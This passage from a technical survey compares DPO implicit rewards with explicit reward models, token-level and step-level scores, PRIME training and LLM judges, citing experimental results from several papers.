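The explicit score of "Sure" rises almost as much as that of "Yes", but its implicit reward falls by the same amount as that of "Nope". With one-token responses, most of the coefficient cancels, leaving π(No) − π(Yes), or 0.2 − 0.5, for any answer outside the training pair, regardless of the answer's meaning.

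Razin and colleagues prove this for fixed representations, one-token responses, a small enough learning rate, and training pairs that both scorers can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, both scorers reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% however long training runs. Each training step changes both tokens' scores by the same amount, so they remain tied, and a tie counts as half correct.

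According to the theorem, as training continues, the explicit model's output layer turns towards the direction of the shortest vector that separates every training pair by at least 1. The model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if this vector does. If the hidden representations don't place "Sure" near "Yes", the explicit model has no advantage.

### Familiar answers to new prompts

The theorem concerns new responses. For new prompts with familiar responses, Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, proved a much more favourable result from nearly the same equations. In their one-token case, the effect of a training pair on the score gap in a new pair is proportional to

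(overlap between the responses) × (similarity between the prompts' representations)

The overlap is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token to the same alternative, and 0 if all four tokens differ. So if "Yes" was preferred to "No" for one prompt, training on that pair also widens the gap between them for any prompt with a similar representation. If the new pair is "Sure" and "Nope", the overlap is 0 and that training does not change the new pair's gap, which agrees with the result of Razin and colleagues.

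Im and Li guarantee a low error rate on new prompts if several conditions hold. The prompts must fall into pairs of clusters, one pair for each concept, such as statements expressing aversion to risk and statements expressing a taste for it. Prompts must lie close to the centre of their cluster, and the directions for different concepts must be at right angles, apart from a component that all prompts share. All prompts in a cluster must have the same better and worse response, and no token may recur across too many concepts. New prompts must come from the same clusters as the training prompts.

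With K concepts and Q training examples in each cluster, the simplified form of their bound on the share of new pairs ranked wrongly is

2 · K · Q² · exp(−Q^(1/4) / 6)

This bound shrinks extremely slowly as Q grows, because Q appears inside the exponential only as a fourth root. Even for a single concept, Q must exceed about 5.6 billion before the bound falls below 1 and rules anything out. The bound is useful mainly for the factors it identifies. More examples per concept make the guarantee easier to obtain, while more concepts and more shared tokens make it harder. The paper also derives a tighter bound.

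Their experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on the bound. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B with DPO to answer whether it would say a given statement, using between 1 and 16 personas, each with its own set of statements. The gap between the right and wrong answers grew on both training and new statements, but it grew more slowly when the model learned more personas at once.

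Razin and colleagues used the same collection of persona statements but changed the wording of the answers. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of scorer to prefer agreement. They then tested the scorers on the original responses and on paraphrases. The figures are averages over four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with all weights trained and three random seeds:

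| Prompts | Responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New prompts | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training prompts | Paraphrased | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| New prompts | Paraphrased | 1.00 | 0.019 |

New prompts made almost no difference to accuracy, but the implicit reward was only 2% accurate on rephrased responses. It ranked nearly all of them backwards, whereas random guessing would get about half right.

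The formula for longer responses can explain the reversal, but the one-token theorem can't because it predicts ties. After the first few words, an agreeing paraphrase's context resembles the agreeing training responses more than the disagreeing ones. Where the paraphrase's next token differs from the one in the agreeing training responses, the negative coefficient lowers its score. The same mechanism raises the disagreeing paraphrase's score.

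The test is extreme because the training data contains only eight different responses, while real preference datasets contain many thousands. With so few, a scorer can fit every pair by recognising the wording, and training doesn't require it to learn anything more general.

### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on ordinary preference data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of scorers on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. They trained another set on RewardMATH, a collection of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and tested it on the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, which cover the same subject but present solutions in a different form.

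| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

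The mathematics scorers give the clearest support for the theory. The explicit reward model and the implicit reward were both about 97% accurate on unseen pairs from their own dataset. On solutions from another source, the explicit model was still about 97% accurate, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to chance.

The chat results are harder to interpret. The explicit model leads by 6.3 points on the reworded pairs and by 10.6 on the original ones. Rewording lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4, so these figures don't show that rewording hurts the implicit reward more. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on the original pairs to the same weakness, because unseen responses from the same dataset also express similar content in different words.

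That is plausible, but in the earlier comparison Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, and the two scorers were never more than 2.7 points apart on its unseen pairs. A gap of ten points must therefore depend partly on something else, perhaps the choice of models or the training settings.

The implicit reward matched or beat the explicit model when the test subject differed from the training subject. It led by almost 10 points on mathematics and code after training on chat. After training on mathematics, the two matched on chat and code, but both were close to chance.

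The ten-point lead doesn't appear in every test either. Lin and colleagues took Gemma-2B scorers trained on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. The explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. The two tests only partly overlap, because the later average also includes RewardMATH and covers six models. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit reward sometimes does better on a new subject. For now, a developer with a chat-trained scorer can't predict which type will judge code better and has to test both.

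Razin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gap and found evidence against both. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* had suggested that the explicit model benefits from a loss that acts only on the final token. The gap remained when they trained explicit models on the representations of all the tokens in a response. It also remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

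### Does a scorer have to learn to write?

Another possible explanation for the gap is that the policy both generates and scores responses, while an explicit reward model only scores them. The implicit reward of a response rises only if the policy becomes more likely to write it, relative to the reference model. For many tasks, such as crosswords and proofs, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. If a policy must learn to produce good answers before its probabilities can identify them, the implicit reward should be less accurate than an explicit one.

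*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that a model needs more capacity to fit DPO's objective. It also argues that DPO learns inefficiently because it adjusts probabilities spread over a huge vocabulary of tokens, most of them rare.

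*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) applies a related idea to the policies themselves. According to Razin and colleagues' summary, it argues that DPO usually does worse than reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model because, in many practical tasks, checking an answer is easier than generating one.

For scoring, Razin and colleagues reply that the implicit reward depends on how much a probability has changed, and a probability can grow enormously while remaining tiny. They prove that an implicit reward can place every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one even if

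π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) · exp(δ/β)

where both sides refer to the total probability of all correct responses. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, and let β be 0.1 and δ be 1. The factor exp(10) is about 22,000. A policy can then score every possible answer to the problem correctly and still write a correct one no more than once in about 45 million attempts.

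The proof constructs such a policy but doesn't show that a real neural network can represent it or that training would find it. The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that follows the available links, visits every point once and returns to the start. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. Both responses listed the points in some order, but only the better response's order formed a Hamiltonian cycle.

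| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

Both scorers started from Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. The policy behind the implicit reward wrote no correct cycles for training or test networks, yet its scores were slightly more accurate than the explicit model's, so it evidently learned to score cycles without learning to write them. The result also fits the token-based account, because every response in this task is a reordering of point labels, and a test response therefore contains few unfamiliar tokens.

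This refutes the strong claim that a policy can't score well without writing well. The workshop paper's weaker claim, that fitting probabilities uses up capacity that would otherwise improve the score, could still be true, because the experiment tested only one artificial task. The experiment also doesn't contradict *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which is about the quality of what policies write. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between checking and generating may explain why DPO policies do worse.

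*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes removing the softmax, the step that turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and reports that this makes the implicit reward more effective. The token-based account would also predict an improvement. In the update formula above, every negative term in the coefficient comes from the softmax. Without it, the coefficient would be 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others. In the setting with fixed representations, raising a sentence's score would then no longer lower its paraphrase's score through differing tokens, though those tokens would not raise it either. However, the new score is no longer a ratio of probabilities, so DPO's link between the score and the best policy no longer applies.

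### Benchmarks of released models

Most published figures for implicit rewards come from benchmarks that test finished models. *RMGAP* tests whether a scorer adjusts its scores to suit the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and each response has a matching prompt, worded three ways, that its style suits. In one item, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request from someone preparing court documents, and a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

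The benchmark includes two 8-billion-parameter models from the Tülu 3 family, an explicit reward model and a DPO policy, built on the same base model:

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr 7B beta, DPO | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| Best explicit model tested | 70.0% | 49.2% |

Each of the four responses is the right choice for one of the prompts. A scorer that ranked them in the same order for every prompt would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. The DPO models are only a few points above that, so their rankings changed little with the style a user had asked for. *RMGAP* rewords the prompts but not the responses, so it doesn't test the weakness to paraphrased responses. The two Tülu models share a base but may have learned from different preference data,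 so the comparison between them is not fully controlled.

This problem is more serious on RewardBench, which lists DPO models alongside explicit reward models. Different developers trained the 14 DPO models discussed earlier, using different base models and different preference data. Lin and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind don't control the training data. A high rank may therefore reflect a good dataset or a strong base model as much as the way the score is computed.

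Lin and colleagues ran the controlled version on a smaller scale, with Gemma-2B and the same data for both scorers:

| Training data | Average, implicit | Average, explicit | Reasoning, implicit | Reasoning, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 60.1% | 56.3% | 73.6% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 61.6% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 70.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.8% | 69.4% | 71.7% | 83.0% |

The explicit model scores higher with two of the three datasets and lower with Arena, mostly because it trails by 12 points on Reasoning. RM-Bench also found DPO models ahead of explicit ones trained on the same data, so explicit models tend to do better, but not always. The dataset mattered more than the type of scorer here. Replacing Arena with UltraFeedback raised the explicit model's average by 13 points, about twice the largest gap between the two scorers in any row.

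## Scores for single tokens and reasoning steps

An explicit reward model normally returns one number for a whole response. The implicit reward comes already divided into parts, because both models' log-probabilities are sums over the tokens:

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t β log [π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the response up to that point. Each term measures how much preference training changed the probability of one token in its context. With β at 0.1, a token that became twice as probable adds about 0.07 to the score, and one that became half as probable subtracts about 0.07. Adding up the terms for one step of a calculation gives a score for that step. If accurate, these token and step scores show where a response goes wrong, unlike a single score for the whole response.

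### What a token's score measures

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, interpret the terms using the soft value, which an earlier section defined for a prompt. An unfinished response has a soft value V too. It is β times the log of the average of exp(reward/β) over the ways the reference model might complete the response. For an optimal policy, the score of a token is

β log [π\*(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)] = r_t + V(after the token) − V(before the token)

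where r_t is any reward paid for that token itself. Labellers judge whole responses, so one can set r_t to zero until the last token. The score is then the change in the response's prospects. In reinforcement learning this quantity is an advantage, which measures how much better a choice is than the situation promised before it.

Take a mathematics prompt and a response of two tokens, an opening word ("Let" or "So") and an answer. A right answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has 0, and β is 1. The reference model uses each opening half the time. It answers correctly 80% of the time after "Let" and 20% of the time after "So". The optimal policy gives these scores:

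| Response | Opening | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let", right answer | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| "Let", wrong answer | 0.24 | −0.86 | −0.62 |
| "So", right answer | −0.32 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| "So", wrong answer | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.62 |

The token "Let" scores above zero because it makes a correct answer more likely. A correct answer scores higher after "So" than after "Let" because the reference model seldom produces one after "So". The two correct responses have the same total score, but it is distributed differently across their tokens.

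The average score at one position, taken over the tokens the reference model would write, equals −β times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is negative whenever training has changed the token probabilities there. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the scores of the better responses often fall during DPO. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those same responses, so the responses are typical of what it writes and must lose probability on average.

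### Why many token scores fit the same preferences

Suppose a different reward scheme adds 3 for writing "Let" and subtracts 3 from the reward for whatever answer follows. Every response keeps its total, so comparisons of whole responses can't show which scheme the labellers had in mind. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. Let Φ be any function of the text so far that is zero once the response ends. Adding Φ(after the token) − Φ(before the token) to every token's reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. The log-ratio gives one scheme from this family, the advantage, which is a sensible convention but isn't determined by the labels.

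With limited data, even the log-ratios themselves are not fixed. Suppose the only training pair prefers "Let" with the right answer to "So" with the wrong one, and the true gap is 1. The optimal policy fits this pair exactly, but so does a policy that raises the probability of "Let" from 0.50 to 0.73 and leaves the answers alone:

| Response | Opening | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let", right answer | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
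| "So", wrong answer | −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |

Both totals match the first table, but this policy assigns all the credit to the opening word. It would also give 0.38 to "Let" followed by a wrong answer. The loss would reflect that mistake only if the data included such a response.

The paper's evidence that real models divide the credit sensibly is thin. Its main example is a summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation, in which the researchers changed an offer of 38k to 250k and an "entry level position" to a "management position". A DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters gave lower scores to the tokens at both errors and scored the rest about as before. The paper gives a few such examples but doesn't count how often the model scores errors this way.

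They also tried beam search, which builds a response token by token and keeps only the most probable partial versions. For an optimal policy, this amounts to searching for the highest penalised reward. Keeping five versions instead of one improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, a sign of over-optimisation.

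### Step scores from labels on final answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Training one usually requires a label for every step, which is expensive. Math-Shepherd produces the labels automatically by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and checking how often these completions reach the right answer. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 extra responses.

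Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to score reasoning steps without step labels. They train an implicit reward on final answers marked right or wrong, then score each step by summing its token terms. Training can use DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions, or a cross-entropy loss on single solutions. The cross-entropy loss is −log σ(r) for a right solution and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a wrong one, where r is the implicit reward.

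Their theoretical argument is that the running total up to token t equals

β log (average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions)

This is the soft value again, and the equation holds for any two language models, however they were trained. But r here is the model's own score for the finished response, which may not reflect whether the response is correct. The equation therefore guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with that final score, and even the policy that credits everything to "Let" satisfies the equation.

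Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, and the scorers started from the same model. Three models of different strength wrote solutions to the 500 problems of MATH-500, and each scorer kept the solution whose lowest step score was highest. A single solution was right 39% of the time on average. The best-of-n figures below are averages over the three models and n = 4, 16 and 64. The last column gives the scorer's accuracy when it solved the problems itself.

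| Scorer | Best-of-n | Solving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, log-probabilities only | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Implicit reward, KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8% | not reported |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |

The cross-entropy scorer slightly outperformed Math-Shepherd and needed about one thirty-ninth of the compute. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't consistently improve the DPO scorer. KTO didn't beat Math-Shepherd and did no better than the model's log-probabilities before KTO training, although Yuan and colleagues write that all their variants beat the baselines.

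The model trained with DPO was the best scorer but the worst at solving problems. This agrees with the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment in the last section, where a policy learned to score solutions it could not write. However, the best-of-n test only measures how well a scorer picks the right solution from several, which it can do without locating the mistake in a wrong one.

### PRIME: updating the scorer during training

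As a policy trains, its responses drift from the text its scorer learned from, so the scorer needs fresh labels. Labelling every step of every new response would be too expensive, but a program can easily check final answers. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a training method that uses these checks as the fresh labels.

The policy, the scorer and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. Each round then works as follows:

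1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks the answers.
2. The method drops prompts that are too easy or too hard, judged by the share of right answers.
3. The scorer computes a log-ratio for every token, and then trains on the new right and wrong labels with the cross-entropy loss.
4. The policy trains on the token scores and the checked outcomes together.

Both kinds of reward are calculated relative to the other responses to the same prompt. The outcome reward is a response's score minus the average score of the others, so if one of four answers is right, it gets 1 and each wrong answer gets −0.33. Each token also receives the discounted sum of the token scores from that point onwards, after a similar subtraction.

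Compared with training on outcomes alone, PRIME reached the same training reward 2.5 times as fast and finished with a reward 6.9% higher. After 240 steps it averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, up from 28.8% at the start. The paper reports an average of 36.9% for the outcome-only run, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1%, so PRIME's lead is about three points, not four. A scorer updated during training did better than a frozen one. Pretraining the scorer on extra responses made the results worse.

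After 592 steps, the PRIME model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which another developer trained from the same base model, on six of the seven benchmarks. According to the abstract, it won on all seven, but it scored 79.2% on MATH-500 and the Qwen model scored 79.8%. The PRIME model used much less data. Hugging Face's *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME* page lists 230,000 fine-tuning examples for it and 2.5 million for the Qwen model. The page also lists 618,000 examples for the Qwen model's reward model, and no separate reward-model data for PRIME.

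The gain over outcome-only training has not appeared on every model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* compared PRIME with GRPO trained only on checked outcomes. PRIME scored higher on two Qwen models (15.2% vs. 14.5%, and 34.4% vs. 33.5%) and lower on two Llama models (3.9% vs. 4.2%, and 9.2% vs. 9.8%). The methods also differ in other details, so these small gaps don't isolate the effect of the token scores.

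### Trained on whole answers, used on partial ones

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* also raises the more basic objection that the training loss constrains only the total score for a finished response, while PRIME and similar methods use the scores of its parts. As in the "Let" example, many ways of dividing the total fit the same labels, so a scorer may credit a formatting habit that happens to accompany right answers.

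The paper's remedy is to train the scorer on partial responses directly. It takes the running total after t tokens and divides it by t:

v(t) = (β/t) · Σ_{i≤t} log [π(y_i|x, y_<i) / π_ref(y_i|x, y_<i)]

Every position in a response then gets the response's final label. Its loss is −log σ(v(t) − m) if the answer was right and −log(1 − σ(v(t) + m)) if it was wrong, where the margin m separates the scores of the two groups. Sound early steps in a failed solution are also labeled "wrong", but these errors average out over many responses. In the example, 80% of the responses that begin with "Let" end in a right answer, so "Let" gets a high score.

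The researchers tested this on best-of-n selection for mathematics problems, with solutions in the format the scorer had trained on, and on ProcessBench, where the scorer must find the first wrong step in solutions with a different format. The ProcessBench figure is an F1 score, which is low if the scorer either misses errors or reports them in correct solutions. "Final answers" below refers to the cross-entropy method of Yuan and colleagues.

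| Model | Best-of-n, final answers | Best-of-n, prefixes | ProcessBench, final answers | ProcessBench, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

On three of the four models, the two scorers were almost equally good at choosing whole solutions, but the prefix-trained one was clearly better at finding errors. The objection predicts this pattern. Prefix training may not explain all of the improvement, because the new method also adds the margin and the division by length. But a variation of the experiment gives evidence that it helped. Giving early prefixes more weight improved error-finding further, to 40.1 on Qwen3-0.6B, and made best-of-n selection worse.

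Better step scores also modestly improved reinforcement learning results. For Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO on checked outcomes alone averaged 14.5%. Adding token scores from the final-answer method lowered this to 13.3%, while adding prefix-trained scores raised it to 16.3%. For Llama-3.2-3B, prefix-trained scores raised the average only from 9.8% to 9.9%. On Llama-3.2-1B, simple updates to the scorer during training drove its accuracy towards chance. This happened because most prompts produced nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, and rebalancing the labels fixed it.

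Even after prefix training, a single token's score predicted almost nothing about whether the final answer would be right. The researchers took 2,500 possible next tokens in partial solutions and had the policy finish each solution once. The correlation between the token's score and a right answer was 0.02. A weak correlation was likely, because a single completion is a noisy measure and one token seldom decides a long solution. The value of the whole prefix was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers. These scores are therefore more credible for long passages than for single tokens.

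### Token scores change during training

Which tokens look important also depends on when training stops. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 examples and recorded the token scores of 200 test samples at 15 points during training. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, were the same early and late in training.

Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that DPO's token scores give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks, and suggest this reflects an early stage of training. Their evidence is that the ranking of tokens gradually approaches the final ranking. But this can't show that the final ranking is right, because any ranking that changes gradually comes to resemble its final state.

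The scores varied more between the later checkpoints at positions where the reference model was less sure which token came next (a rank correlation of 0.86). A large score at such a position is therefore weaker evidence than the same score where the reference model was confident.

Their training method, Se-DPO, uses both facts. A small network looks at the size of each token's score and the reference model's uncertainty, and assigns the token a weight in the DPO loss. The weights average 1 within a response and change as training proceeds. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on pairs that a reward model had ranked, the results were:

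| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Weights fixed early in training | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Changing the weights during training clearly helped on the first two benchmarks. Se-DPO's responses were about a fifth longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, but it still led by 47.4% to 38.2% after a correction for length. The drop on MT-Bench is a more serious concern because the score also fell in a second run with a different ranker. In that run, Se-DPO scored above 9 for writing and below 5 for reasoning, coding and mathematics. The weights evidently helped with the style of general chat, but there is no evidence in these results that they identify the tokens a calculation depends on.

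### Is there a reward in any model's logits?

In *Generalist Reward Models* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that, even without preference training, every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the argument, and *LC-ERD* (2026) restates the proof.

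A language model's probabilities are the softmax of its raw outputs, the logits. In reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, the optimal policy is also a softmax, applied to Q-values, which measure the total future reward after each choice. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards and looks for the Q-values that best explain an expert's behaviour. Predicting the next token in human text has the same mathematical form, with the writers as the experts, so the logits can serve as Q-values. The reward of a token is then its Q-value minus the value of the position it leads to:

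r_t = f_t(y_t) − log Σ_v exp f_{t+1}(v)

Here f_t(v) is the logit of token v at position t, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the training text comes from near-optimal experts. Rafailov and colleagues had already noted that any language model's logits are optimal Q-values for some reward, though that reward need not be well behaved. This is true even of a model trained on bad advice. Human text also contains errors, jokes and spam, and a model that predicts it well gives those high probability too.

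Next-token training doesn't uniquely determine the token rewards computed from a model's logits. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the training loss stays the same. But it raises the reward for the token at that position by 5 and lowers the reward for the previous token by 5. *LC-ERD* concludes that the logits are the Q-values, which is true only up to such shifts.

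Adding up the token rewards removes most of this ambiguity and shows what the reward amounts to. Each log-sum cancels against the normalisation of the next token's probability, which leaves

Σ_t r_t = log π(y|x) + a constant for the prompt

Without discounting, ranking whole responses by this reward is therefore the same as ranking them by raw log-probability, which earlier sections showed works badly for summaries and chat. It works better in mathematics, where Yuan and colleagues raised best-of-n accuracy using the log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although that model had already gone through preference training.

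*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* tested the logit reward alongside four trained scorers. The logit reward came last in best-of-n selection on all four models. With Qwen3-8B, using it to choose from 64 solutions gave 57.6% on MATH-500, while the policy's own solutions averaged 60.8% in a separate test. On ProcessBench, the logit reward scored about 30 regardless of the model's size. It did better than final-answer training for the two smallest models (30.6 vs. 25.4 and 30.2 vs. 27.9) but far worse for Qwen3-8B (30.8 vs. 42.2).

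*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) points out that training a policy on rewards of this kind also favours trivial text. If each token's reward is its log-probability under a fixed model, a token with probability 0.9 receives −0.11 and one with probability 0.1 receives −2.30, so the policy does best at any given position by choosing the most predictable token. The paper proposes comparing a specialist model, fine-tuned on good examples from the domain, with a generalist model, and adjusting the result for each token's probability. The generalist model serves as a baseline, as the reference model does in the implicit reward.

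## Asking the model for a verdict in words

The scores described so far measure how likely the model is to write a given response. A developer can instead put the response into a prompt and ask the model whether it is good. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. The developer can ask for a grade (such as a mark from 1 to 5), a choice between two responses, or a plain yes or no. For a yes-or-no question, the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" can serve as the score, so the model needn't write anything.

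### Two scores from one model

One model can give a verdict and an implicit reward that disagree. Suppose its preference training favoured friendly full sentences, and a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. With β at 0.1 and invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Response | Reference probability | Probability after training | Implicit reward | Probability of "Yes" when asked if it is correct |
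|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.97 |
| "Happy to help! It's Sydney." | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Training made the bare answer a quarter as likely and the friendly one, which names the wrong city, twenty times as likely, so the implicit reward favours the friendly answer. The verdict depends on what the model learned about Australia, and it ranks the two answers correctly. Neither number is wrong, because the implicit reward measures how much training changed a text's likelihood, while the verdict is the model's judgement of the text. The verdict isn't always the better guide, since a small model may have learned to write what labellers like without being able to recognise it in a text it is shown.

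*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured how often a model's grades disagree with its implicit reward. After each of three rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as two unrelated scorers would. Most of this disagreement is probably due to the model being a weak judge. After this kind of training, Mistral-7B's verdicts on RewardBench were right about 50% of the time and Mistral-7B-Instruct's about 60%.

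How much preference training improves a model's verdicts depends on what the training pairs contained. A chat model learns from pairs of answers, so any skill at judging is a side effect, whereas a trained judge learns from pairs of judgements in which the preferred one reached the right verdict. The judge also has an implicit reward, but that reward scores judgements rather than answers, so a developer who wants to rank answers has to use the judge's written verdict.

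### Verdicts from ordinary chat models

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, tested how well models judge without any training for it. Here IPO stands for implicit preference optimisation, which is unrelated to the identity preference optimisation of an earlier section. They ask whether a response is suitable and compute

score = P("Yes") / [P("Yes") + P("No")]

In one example, the prompt asks for a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number. The correct program scores 0.67. A second program has an extra line that returns 2 instead of the correct 1 when n is 2, and it scores 0.35.

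The researchers compared this score on RewardBench with asking the same models for a grade of up to 5:

| Model | Accuracy, probability of "Yes" | Accuracy, grades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 71.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.1% | 17.4% |

The grades look worse than guessing because ties counted as errors, and the models often gave both responses the same grade, which almost never happens with probabilities. The comparison therefore shows that whole-number grades are too coarse to separate most pairs, but not that the models ranked the responses backwards.

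Some of the high scores are doubtful. On mathematics, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was right 88% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model only 55%. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at checking proofs, so its score may reflect the format of the solutions more than their correctness. The result also contradicts the paper's statement that larger models consistently did better.

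The wording of the question also greatly affects accuracy. Garg and colleagues wrote a separate question for each category, such as code or safety. When they assigned the questions at random instead, the average accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 77.7% to 58.4%. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 56% to 21%, meaning it chose the wrong solution most of the time.

Garg and colleagues also tried four code models and four mathematics models. The best code models, from the Qwen family, judged about as well as an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters. All four mathematics models did worse than both that reward model and a general instruction-tuned model. They suspect that training on long worked solutions left these models poor at answering in one word. Letting the models write out their working before answering yes or no would test this.

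Developers can also train the "Yes" score directly, by raising the probability of "Yes" for better responses and of "No" for worse ones. Razin and colleagues analysed a step of this training. Its loss includes only the output tokens "Yes" and "No", so the wording of a response affects its score mainly through the model's hidden representation, as in an explicit reward model. This should largely remove the token-based errors of the implicit reward. In the experiment with persona statements, the implicit reward ranked nearly all the paraphrased answers backwards, while scorers trained this way ranked them all correctly.

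### Training a judge on people's choices

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) set out the main ways to train a judge on preference pairs. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed it a prompt with two responses, and had it name the better one. The simplest method raises the probability of the answer that matches the dataset's label, without having the model reason first.

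A judge that reasons first is harder to train, because the dataset records which response won but not why. Mahan and colleagues had the model write its own reasoning and verdict for each pair, then checked the verdict against the label. They trained one version to imitate the judgements (reasoning and verdict together) that reached the correct verdict. They trained another with the DPO loss, using a correct judgement as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.

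They trained on UltraFeedback, and used RewardBench as the unfamiliar test:

| Scorer | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, verdict only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained judge, reasoning first | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Trained judge, verdict only | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Trained judge, imitating right judgements | 67.4% | about the same as untrained |
| Trained judge, DPO on judgements | 73.9% | 81.9% |

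An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs also reached 73–74% on UltraFeedback but was less accurate than the verdict-only judge on RewardBench. Elsewhere the paper reports 77.8% on RewardBench for the untrained reasoning judge, so DPO added between four and seven points. Training the model to imitate correct judgements added almost nothing. A model already writes correct judgements some of the time, and the wrong ones evidently provide the information it lacks.

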